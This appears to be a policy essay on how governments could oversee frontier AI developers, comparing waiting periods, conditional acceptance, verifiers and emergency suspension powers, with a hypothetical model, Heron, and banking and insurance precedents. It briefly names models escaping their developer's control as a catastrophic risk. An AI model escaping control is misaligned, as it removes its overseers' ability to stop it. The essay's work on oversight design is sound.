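Developers also use their best models to help build the next ones. The industry calls this recursive self-improvement, and it could speed itself up as the models improve. METR found in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

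On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One is a speed limit on AI improving itself. A developer that had trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Companies would also have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or deploying one internally, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

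Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which Amodei describes as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during those 14 days.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a broader rule. The developer would send an auditor a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, it could use that version only for safety testing. The auditor could authorise earlier use in an emergency, for example if a harmful model was already causing damage and a patched one could counter it.

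| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's current practice | annawang's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 |
| The clock starts when | The developer has trained the model | The developer has trained the model | The developer files the model's fingerprint |
| During the wait, the developer may not use the model for | Improving future frontier models | Research to make future models more capable | Anything except safety testing |

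Amodei's waiting period would mainly slow AI development, and critics doubt it would do so by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers kept using the company's previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. The figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how quickly AI could automate research, but the reason for the small effect seems sound regardless.

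Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14 days and thinks Anthropic should stop whether or not its rivals do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

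A waiting period can help a regulator even if it barely slows the industry. Sixty days is long enough to read a model report, ask questions and repeat some of the tests, provided the regulator receives the evidence at the start. Amodei's plan would also require testing by the government or licensed third parties, with the power to block internal training as well as releases. Without some such power, the developer could wait out the 60 days and then proceed.

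A waiting period that applies only before release can leave a regulator unaware of models already in use inside the company. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models while it improves its safeguards against misuse. During such a pause, a regulator notified only before release might hear nothing from the company for months, even as the company's staff used more capable models. The FDA reviews a drug before the first volunteer takes it, and the EPA reviews a chemical before a company starts producing it. The closest equivalent for an AI model is review before its first use inside the company.

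A waiting period triggered by internal use is harder to enforce than one triggered by release, which is public, because only the company knows when its engineers first used a new model to write code. Developers also save many versions of a model during training, so a law has to specify which of them count. Under annawang's proposal, a family of models is covered once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and a developer that wrongly treats a model as exempt pays a penalty. The developer may continue training during the wait, partly because banning it would encourage the developer to submit fewer versions for testing.

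Even the broader rule would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing the models at the time and annawang's rule permits safety testing. A waiting period can keep a developer from relying on a model too soon, but it does not make the tests safe.

A good law would probably require the developer to give notice and wait before putting a much more capable model into general use inside the company, and to give a second, shorter notice before release, covering whatever had changed. If the regulator missed something both times, it would need some way to act after release, such as the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. The EU already requires early notice based on computing power, but does not make the developer wait after giving it.

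Safety frameworks need different treatment because companies revise them so often. If each version had to wait 90 days, most of the versions Anthropic published in the first half of 2026 would have been out of date before they took effect. A legislature could require notice and a wait only for changes that weaken a commitment, so that developers could tighten their frameworks at once. Someone would still have to judge which changes count as weakening, and that will not always be obvious.

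### Heron and the 30 days

A duty to give notice, with no waiting period, would not delay Acme. It could tell the regulator about Heron on the morning of 1 June and release the model that afternoon.

With a 30-day wait, Acme would have to file by 2 May. The value of the wait would depend on the grounds on which officials could object. If they had to persuade a court that Heron was dangerous, as in merger cases, they would have a month to gather evidence and defend a standard of acceptable risk. A rule like the FDA's would suit them better. Acme's filing might report only that Heron fell below the company's biological-weapons threshold, and officials could put the release on hold until they had the test results, without first having to prove anything about the threshold. Once they saw that Heron gives novices real help with a known pathogen, they could keep the hold in place because of that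 risk.

But if nobody read the filing in time, Heron would go on sale on 1 June with its threshold unchanged. Under the chemicals rule, Acme would have to wait for a finding before selling it. If the regulator were as slow as the EPA has been, a competitor with a good framework would face a long wait too.

The federal arrangements of 2026 might not apply to Heron. The June order's test measures skill at cyberattacks, so if Heron were mediocre at those, it would never become a covered frontier model, however much information about pathogens it could provide. The government could still send Acme an export letter if it learned of the danger some other way.

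Suppose Acme finished training Heron on 1 April. Under Amodei's proposal, Acme could not use Heron to improve its next frontier model during a 60-day wait ending on 31 May. The wait itself would not stop Acme's staff from using Heron for other work, including biology, but annawang's rule would. Both rules apply only to a model that is much more capable than those before it. If Acme decided whether Heron met that condition, it could describe Heron as a modest improvement and start using it on 1 April.

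## Conditional acceptance and the power to intervene later

Under a waiting period, the regulator can either object or let the developer go ahead. Conditional acceptance adds a third option, in which the regulator lets the framework stand, names its defects and sets a deadline for fixing them. This is useful when a framework is mostly sound but has one bad part, because blocking all of it would leave the developer with no framework in force.

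Conditional acceptance differs from full approval because the framework is in force while the developer fixes it. It also differs from an emergency power, which officials can use only when a model is dangerous, no matter how bad the developer's framework is.

| | Full approval | Conditional acceptance | Emergency power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework before officials act | Has no effect | In force | In force |
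| What officials must find before they can demand a change | That the framework is not good enough to approve | A defect in the framework | A danger that is present or close |
| What they can require | Changes before the framework takes effect | Repair of named defects by a deadline | A halt to a particular model, or limits on it |
| If they do nothing | The developer waits | The framework stands | The model stays in use |

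### Living wills for large banks

The closest precedent comes from American banking. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires the largest banks to file resolution plans, also known as living wills. In its plan, a bank explains how it could go through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way. Like an AI developer, the bank writes the document itself and describes what it would do in a disaster that may never happen.

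The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the plans. Each plan has a public part and a confidential part. The agencies post the public parts online, as Shearman & Sterling's *US Federal Banking Agencies Release Public Sections of Resolution Plans* (2016) describes, and the Federal Reserve publishes the feedback letters. Outsiders can therefore read the regulators' objections but not the full plans.

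The agencies sort the problems they find into two grades. A *deficiency* contributes to a finding that the plan is "not credible" or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy. A *shortcoming* is a weakness that both agencies have identified but do not consider a deficiency, according to ABF Journal. A bank can generally leave a shortcoming until its next full plan. If the agencies jointly find a plan not credible, the consequences become more severe over time:

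1. The bank must repair the deficiencies by a deadline.
2. If it fails, the agencies may jointly require it to hold more capital or cash, or may restrict its growth, activities or operations.
3. If it still has not repaired them two years after those requirements began, the agencies may order it to sell parts of its business.

The agencies do not have to show at any of these stages that the bank is in trouble. They can limit the growth of a healthy, profitable bank because its plan for handling its own failure is bad.

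### The 2016 round

On 13 April 2016 the agencies announced their decisions on the plans that eight of the largest American banks had filed the previous July. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Judgment on 2015 Domestic First Wave Resolution Plans* (2016), this was the first time they had jointly found any plan not credible. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) gives the results.

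| Banks | Finding | Deadline for repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street, Wells Fargo | Both agencies found the plan not credible | 1 October 2016 for deficiencies |
| Goldman Sachs | Only the FDIC found the plan not credible | July 2017 plan |
| Morgan Stanley | Only the Federal Reserve found the plan not credible | July 2017 plan |
| Citigroup | Neither agency found the plan not credible, but both saw shortcomings | July 2017 plan |

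Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley benefited from the agencies' disagreement, because a bank has to fix deficiencies only if both regulators find against its plan (Lambert, 2016). The two banks still had to report on their progress by October, but they did not face sanctions if they missed that date.

On 13 December the agencies announced that four of the five banks had fixed their deficiencies and that Wells Fargo had not, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016). Wells Fargo had fixed a governance problem, but two others remained, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2016). One was "legal entity rationalization", or simplifying a bank's subsidiaries so that they could be sold or closed separately. The other was "shared services", such as computer systems that several parts of the bank use and would still need during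 a bankruptcy.

The agencies restricted the growth of Wells Fargo's international and nonbank businesses and gave it until 31 March 2017 to submit a revised resolution plan. If it failed again, they could cap the assets of its nonbank operations and broker-dealer business at 30 September 2016 levels, and after December 2018 they could order it to sell assets or operations, according to American Banker's *Wells Flunks Second Living Wills Test; Growth Restricted*. On 24 April 2017 the agencies announced that the bank had fixed the remaining deficiencies and that they had lifted the restrictions, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017).

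All five banks made the required corrections within about a year of the first letters, and only Wells Fargo needed a sanction. The sanction was serious enough to matter to the bank but mild enough for the agencies to use. Officials would have found it much harder to justify closing a solvent bank over flawed paperwork.

However, the reviews were slow, with two large agencies taking about nine months to judge these plans. The Government Accountability Office recommended a longer gap between filings to give regulators time to review each plan and banks time to use the feedback, according to FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations*.

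### Did the plans get better?

According to the agencies, the banks made the required changes. When the agencies judged the next full plans in December 2017, they found no deficiencies at any of the eight banks, though four still had shortcomings. But the officials who judged whether the banks had made the changes were the same ones who had told them what to change.

Some indirect evidence comes from investors. In a New York Fed staff report, *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"*, Cetorelli and Traina (2018) compared banks that had to write living wills with a weighted mix of similar firms that did not. They found that the requirement raised the banks' annual cost of capital by about 0.22 percentage points, which they took as a sign that investors had become less confident of a government rescue. The study measures the effect of the whole requirement, so it can't show how much the 2016 letters contributed.

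None of the eight banks has failed since, so nobody knows whether their plans would work. AI safety frameworks have a similar problem, because a regulator can make a developer write a better plan for a catastrophe long before anyone can test it. But a biological-weapons threshold is somewhat easier to check than a bankruptcy plan, because officials can compare it with the results of tests on real models.

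### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act would have "very large" developers each hire a verifier, a licensed private organisation, to assess whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. These are developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. The assessment would cover both released models and those used only by the developer's own staff.

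A verifier would have access to unredacted records and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not privately negotiate changes to a finished draft. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to submit a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether a developer had made the recommended corrections.

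The verifier's main reason to be strict would be the risk of losing its licence. According to the U.S. House of Representatives text of the bill, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for the Under Secretary to judge. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if a model the verifier had assessed proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier showed that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer then failed to make. A verifier worried about its licence would therefore tend to report too many problems rather than too few.

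Other parts of the bill could make a verifier less strict. Developers would choose from the licensed verifiers, so a verifier known for being strict could lose business. People injured by a catastrophe could sue the verifier only if they proved wilful misconduct. The scheme could also be delayed by slow licensing, because developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one able to take on a client.

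Section 5 resembles the banks' regime, except that it does not clearly require developers to fix the problems a verifier finds. A developer would have to respond to the verifier's recommendations, but the bill's penalties do not clearly cover one that honestly declines to follow them. The Under Secretary's rules would have to address "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might allow a rule forcing developers to fix problems. But the phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing verifiers, so it could equally refer only to them.

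Congress could settle this by adding a deadline and a moderate sanction. The sanction might be a ban on releasing a more capable model until the developer has repaired its framework, similar to the limits on Wells Fargo's growth. The regulator could use this ban much more easily than a shutdown because the developer could keep selling its existing models, but it would still delay a release the developer badly wants.

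### Emergency orders for 45 and 90 days

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a separate emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would have up to four stages.

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days.
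2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. The order ends seven days after that decision, if this is sooner than the 45-day limit.
3. **Final order.** While the provisional order is still in force, the Secretary can replace it with a final one, which requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
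4. **Court.** Once there is a final order, the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. The court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

A model could therefore be off the market for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to make a second written finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to 10 years in prison. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by releasing a slightly altered copy.

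The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would probably rule out another export letter like the one that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026, if officials cited such a risk. They might still be able to send one for another reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign army.

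The bill has sponsors from both parties, but its prospects are uncertain. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Anthropic's leaked draft

In June Anthropic called on Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments, according to Quartz (2026). It then circulated a draft bill among congressional offices, which *Politico* published on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only if the risk met all of these conditions, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes:

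- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

These limits are close to those in section 8. The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model.

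| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court |
| The model during the dispute | Suspended or restricted | Available unless the court orders otherwise |
| How far the court defers to officials | It overturns only arbitrary or unlawful orders | It decides every question "without deference" |
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence and must submit their methods | Register with the Department and certify themselves |

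Critics argued that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out much of their argument. The Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

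The critics also complained about the evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer developers "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim saw improvements over the FRONTIER Act, though, including good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

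*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply posted by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that courts should act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace and chemical dangers, but that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. Cimino agreed that the bar must not be so high that officials never use the power. The damage thresholds came from California law, and Cimino thought it was probably time to reconsider them. Anthropic also promised to rewrite the clauses that override state laws.

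Mowshowitz was not satisfied, because he thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, since some mistakes with frontier AI would be irreversible. He noted that under workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer.

The draft could leave federal officials weaker than they are now, depending on whether they could still use export controls. Stanciuc reports that the draft barred every other agency or official from suspending a model, while Cimino wrote that it would not replace export controls. If Cimino is right, the government would keep the power it used in June, but the complaint about state courts applies under either account.

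After the June order, Anthropic has good reason to fear abuse. The FRONTIER Act addresses much of that concern by requiring written reasons, time limits and a hearing, while still letting officials act the same day. Its weak point is the first 45 days, when a court could ordinarily hear only a constitutional challenge. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could do real damage in that time, though a second provisional order would need materially different facts. Letting a judge review the provisional order within a few days, while it stays in force, would protect companies better than making officials win in court first.

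### Can an emergency power correct a weak framework?

A weak framework is rarely an emergency. Its thresholds might be far too high for years before the developer trains a model capable enough for the error to matter. The bank regulators could act on a bad plan while the bank was healthy, but the Secretary would be unable to act on a weak framework until there was a dangerous model.

How long the Secretary would have to wait depends on the meaning of "imminent". The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of great harm. Read literally, these definitions cover a risk that exists now, even if the harm is months away. On that reading, the Secretary could act against almost any model with badly inadequate safeguards. A court might well reject it because it makes the word "imminent"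 almost redundant, and a cautious Secretary might not want to test it.

Even on a broad reading, the Secretary could act only on models, not frameworks. An order could allow a model back on sale once the developer added specified safeguards, which amounts to conditional acceptance of that model. But the developer could leave its framework unchanged and apply the same poor threshold to its next model, unless that model was similar enough for the order to cover it.

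Officials also have to know about the danger. Under section 5, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. This duty is probably the most useful connection between the two sections. Only very large developers would have a verifier, so for smaller ones the Secretary would depend on incident reports, the developers' own summaries and whistleblowers.

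The threat of a suspension might still improve frameworks that officials never intervene in. A developer with a sound threshold is more likely to notice a dangerous model before the government does, and 45 days off the market would be very expensive. This incentive seems real but weak, since a developer can reasonably expect officials to hardly ever use such a drastic power, whereas the penalty Wells Fargo faced was smaller but far more likely.

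It is still reasonable to keep the emergency power narrow, because a Secretary who could suspend any model over a disputed paragraph in a framework would have something close to full approval power without having to read frameworks in advance. The FRONTIER Act instead leaves the framework's contents to regulations on minimum requirements. But those regulations would apply to every developer, and neither they nor section 8 clearly lets an official tell one developer to fix a specific defect by a certain date.

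### Acme gets a deadline

Suppose a regulator had the bank agencies' powers and told Acme on 1 March 2027 that its biological-weapons threshold was a deficiency. The regulator would not need to know anything about Heron, because it could tell from the wording alone that no foreseeable model could reach the threshold. Acme would have to replace the threshold, and if it refused, the regulator could restrict its growth. Of the designs between publication and approval, this one deals most directly with the defect in Acme's framework.

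Conditional acceptance could fail if developers have too long to fix deficiencies. The banks had 171 days. Given the same time, Acme would have until 19 August and could sell Heron under the old threshold for more than eleven weeks. An AI law would need a much shorter deadline, or a requirement that the developer fix any deficiency before its next release.

If Acme were large enough for section 5 to apply, its verifier would see both the threshold and Heron's test results. The verifier would have good reason to report the problem, because it could otherwise lose its licence over Heron. Acme might answer that it "intends to review" its threshold, and the verifier could tell the Under Secretary that this was inadequate. As drafted, the bill does not clearly require Acme to do anything more.

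The Secretary could use section 8 once there was evidence that Heron gives novices real help with a known pathogen. Acme would deny that the danger was imminent and would point out that rival models offer the same help. While Acme and the Secretary argued, a provisional order could keep Heron off the market or block its answers about pathogens. Acme would probably add safeguards to Heron to end the order, but it could leave its threshold unchanged.

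Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to prove the danger to a judge, who would also have to weigh the harm to Acme's business. The judge would rule only on Heron, so the threshold would stay in place even if the Department won everything it asked for.

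## How the designs compare in scrutiny, leverage and workload

Conditional acceptance is the only design short of full approval that would let an official order Acme to replace its biological-weapons threshold. It also takes more staff than most of the others, because someone has to read each framework, list its defects and check that the developer has fixed them.

The table compares each design with full approval. The last column gives the outcome for Acme's unreachable threshold and for its new model, Heron.

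| Design | Who reads | How deeply | If the regulator is silent | Strongest sanction | Main running cost | What happens to Acme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certified publication | Anyone who chooses to | Public text only | Developer goes ahead | Bad publicity | Almost none | A biologist may spot the flaw, and Acme may ignore it |
| Minimum content | Public, attorney general, sometimes an auditor | Headings, and whether the developer kept its promises | Developer goes ahead | $1 million to $3 million per violation in the state laws | Investigations and lawsuits | The threshold is probably lawful |
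| Comply or explain | Public, perhaps an official | Departures from the standard | Developer goes ahead | Penalty for giving no reason | Checking explanations | Acme explains the threshold and keeps it |
| Endorsed code | Regulator reads the code | Closely for the code, less so for each framework | Developer goes ahead | Whatever the underlying law provides | Keeping the code current | Acme must justify the threshold, but officials must prove a breach |
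| Confidential filing | A few officials | Often only summaries | Developer goes ahead | Fine for not filing or for lying | Reading filings | An official may spot the flaw but cannot correct it |
| EU model reports | AI Office | Full framework, test results and samples | Developer goes ahead | Fine of 3% of turnover, or recall | Technical staff | Officials can require safeguards on Heron, probably after release |
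| Comment without a veto | Regulator, then the public | Closely, with written questions | Developer goes ahead | None for declining the advice | Writing letters and reading replies | Acme may rewrite the threshold or refuse |
| Waiting period | Regulator | As closely as the time allows | Developer goes ahead when the period ends | A hold, if the law allows one | Enough staff to meet deadlines | Officials can hold Heron, but the threshold may survive |
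| Conditional acceptance | Regulator | Closely, then again after repairs | Framework stands | Limits on growth or new releases | Repeat reviews | Acme must replace the threshold, perhaps after releasing Heron |
| Emergency power | Officials who learn of a danger | One model | Model stays in use | Suspension | A team on call | Officials can stop Heron, but the threshold survives |
| Full approval | Regulator | Every filing | Developer waits | Refusal | Reviewing everything on time | Acme must rewrite the threshold first, if officials understand it |

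Two of the eleven designs, conditional acceptance and full approval, let officials order Acme to rewrite the threshold. Three more let officials restrict Heron while the threshold stays in place: EU model reports, a waiting period with a power to object, and an emergency power. Under the other six, Acme can keep the threshold and sell Heron unless someone proves that it has broken the law.

This tally depends on a competent official reading the right document in time. It also covers each design separately, although real laws combine several. The minimum-content design would do better if a regulation under the FRONTIER Act had already banned the trick Acme used.

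### Where the order reverses

Published comments and emergency orders have nearly opposite strengths. Comments would probably expose Acme's flaw quickly but could not make Acme fix it. An emergency order could take Heron off the market the same day, but officials would first have to learn of a danger, and they might never have read Acme's framework.

Conditional acceptance is better than a waiting period at correcting the framework, but it can be worse at stopping a particular model, because Acme could sell Heron until the deadline for fixing the framework.

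Full approval gives officials the most leverage but can leave them less time for each document. Suppose a regulator has ten reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year, and twelve developers each revise their frameworks five times a year. Under full approval, the reviewers must rule on all 60 versions and have about 267 hours for each. If they could only comment, they could choose to read one version in four and spend almost 1,070 hours on each. They would miss more flaws in the versions they skipped but probably fewer in those they read.

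The size of a sanction is a poor guide to how much it influences developers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that a 3% fine would cost Google's parent company, Alphabet, more than €9 billion, but the Commission has not yet fined a developer under the AI Act. Bank regulators did impose a much milder sanction, limits on Wells Fargo's growth, and the bank repaired its plan within months.

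An investigation may still have some effect before any fine. The Commission opened proceedings against X a few months after the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest ones. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw officials demanding information and pursuing specific failures. If so, the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic may already be having some of the effect of a sanction.

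Whether publication or confidential filing is more likely to expose a flaw also depends on the kind of flaw. Publication lets thousands of potential critics examine Acme's threshold, but a badly designed biology test may be visible only to an official who has the test materials.

### A formula for staff

A regulator can estimate how many reviewers it needs with a simple formula:

**staff = filings per year × share reviewed × hours per review ÷ hours per staff-year**

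If a regulator receives 20 model reports a year and reviews all of them, and each employee works 1,600 hours a year, it needs a quarter of one person's time at 20 hours a report. At 300 hours a report it needs 3.75 people, and at 3,000 hours it needs 37.5.

Those three figures for hours are assumptions. Twenty hours might be enough to read a report and look for obvious gaps. Three hundred might let several specialists read it closely and exchange questions with the developer, and 3,000 might let them repeat important tests and design new ones. Other regulators' records provide a few real figures for comparison.

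| Hours per review | Basis | Staff for 20 reports a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Ordinary American mine safety plan: a couple of days, according to officials Braithwaite interviewed | 0.2 |
| 20 | Assumption | 0.25 |
| 95 | SEC filing reviews: about 10,000 over two years by 299 employees | 1.2 |
| 240 | Innovative mine safety plan: up to 30 days, from the same officials | 3 |
| 300 | Assumption | 3.75 |
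| 3,000 | Assumption | 37.5 |

The SEC figure counts all the employees' working time as review time, so the true number is lower. The mine plans come from an approval regime, so 240 hours is the best-sourced upper bound for approving a document. It is probably too low for approving a model, because a reviewer who doubts a developer's biology test may have to run another one. Other approval regimes mostly report how long a decision took, which can differ greatly from the hours officials spent on it.

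The annual average also leaves out the effect of deadlines. An employee who works 1,600 hours a year works about 133 hours a month. If the law gives officials 30 days to complete a 3,000-hour review, the regulator needs 22 or 23 people for it. If three developers released models in the same month, it would need 67 or 68. A regulator without a deadline could spread the same work over the year, but the models would be on sale by the time it finished.

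Reviewing only some of the filings saves a lot of time. In California, reading 48 quarterly summaries a year at 20 hours each would take 0.6 of a full-time reviewer. Checking one in ten of them for 300 hours each would add 0.9. Full approval does not allow sampling, because every applicant needs an answer. If officials had to approve 20 models at 3,000 hours each and 60 framework versions at 300 hours each, they would need nearly 49 full-time reviewers.

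The formula leaves out the cost of enforcement. A state that sues a large developer may need lawyers and expert witnesses for years, and a regulator that recalls a model will probably face an appeal. Designs in which nobody reviews the filings, such as minimum content, can still become expensive when an official wants to prove that a developer broke the law.

### Staff and budgets today

Before its powers took effect, the AI Office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the staff of the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36.

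If those 36 people did nothing but read 20 model reports a year, they could spend 2,880 hours on each, so the Office could in principle come close to the most demanding case in the table. But the staff also hold dialogues with developers, follow up incidents and prepare formal requests. If they spent a third of their time reading reports, they would have 960 hours for each one, still far more than the SEC spends on a company.

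That seems to conflict with the widespread complaint that the Office has too few people. Five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May that its resources did not match its tasks. Christoph calls the Office significantly under-resourced and reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even at 3,000 hours per report, 20 reports a year would require less than a quarter of that staff.

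The number of filings could explain most of the difference, since hundreds of models may eventually cross the Act's computing threshold. With 200 reports a year, the 36 employees would have at most 288 hours for each, and Pour Demain's 160 would have 1,280. Spending 3,000 hours on each report would take 375 people. Pour Demain's figure therefore looks generous for today's handful of leading developers, but fairly modest if the threshold stays where it is.

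The Office is growing. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU announced 38 additional staff on 31 July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 40 new contract positions in two units, and MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* earlier reported a plan to hire 53. These plans probably overlap, so adding them would overstate the growth. A member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act has asked in the European Business Review for more than 200 staff across two of the Office's units.

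Money may be less of an obstacle than hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the Office's budget as €46.5 million, against £100 million for Britain's equivalent institute when it began. But if each reviewer cost €150,000 a year, an illustrative assumption, 37.5 reviewers would cost only about €5.6 million. Hiring them is harder because the Commission employs only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities, and Transformer reports that some candidates have taken other jobs while waiting for a decision. The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. If each gave ten eight-hour days a year, the panel would add the equivalent of three full-time reviewers.

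More reviewers would not help much without access to the models. The Next Web reports that the Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, in the first half of 2026. Since August the Office has been able to demand access.

In the United States, CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its position is uncertain. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it in November as "tiny", without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved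 a bill in June that would establish the center in law and authorise funding for it.

These changes matter most for proposals that rely on CAISI's comments, because developers may discount the comments if they think the White House decides their content. Adding 37 or 38 evaluators would greatly enlarge an office that reporters call tiny.

The state offices do not appear to have published how many people they have assigned to frontier AI. One or two well-qualified people could read California's quarterly summaries. New York's office could use developers' fees to expand, but its reviewers would have almost nothing to read until it requires more than disclosure statements.

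### Insurance rates as a natural comparison

American insurance offers the closest thing to a direct comparison of these designs within one industry, because each state decides how its regulator oversees the rates insurers charge. PropertyCasualty360's *Regulation of Rating Laws* (2014) summarises the main systems, each of which has an approximate equivalent in AI oversight.

| Insurance system | When the insurer may charge the new rate | Equivalent for a safety framework |
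|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | After the regulator approves it | Full approval |
| A "deemer" period | After a fixed time, unless the regulator objects | Waiting period |
| File and use | As soon as it files | Filing before the framework takes effect |
| Use and file | Before it files | Filing afterwards |

States also mix the systems. In Arizona, insurers file workers' compensation rates before using them, but they can use rates for most other property and casualty insurance first and file within 30 days, according to NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025). The systems can also be more alike in practice than in name, since a state that requires approval but treats 30 days of silence from the regulator as consent is in effect using a waiting period.

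Researchers have often compared states by loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. A higher ratio means customers get more back for what they pay, but it can also mean insurers are losing money. Most early studies found that rate regulation made no significant difference to the ratio.

Klein reached the opposite conclusion in a doctoral dissertation on private car insurance, which used regressions to explain differences between states from 1973 to 1982. It classed regulators as stricter if they made insurers lower their rates to reflect investment income. Stricter regulation was associated with higher loss ratios, which suggests that what officials demand of a filing may matter more than whether they see it before or after the insurer uses it. States did not adopt strict rules at random, though, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

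More recent work is mostly about delay. *Rate Regulation in Personal Auto Insurance*, from the industry-supported Insurance Research Council, found that getting a car insurance rate through the regulatory process became more cumbersome between 2010 and 2023 under every type of system. File and use evidently did not protect insurers from slow reviews, probably because an insurer that expects an objection has a reason to settle it before charging the new rate.

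Canada uses only prior approval and file-and-use. The C.D. Howe Institute's *The Price of Over-Regulation* argues that the usual case for controlling rates assumes there will be no sudden shocks. Without shocks, a regulator could fix prices far in advance and customers could plan around them. The study's author told Canadian Underwriter (2025) that the pandemic and the trade war with the United States make such long-term commitments difficult. A safety framework that takes a year to approve would have a similar weakness, since the developer could be applying thresholds written for an older generation of models.

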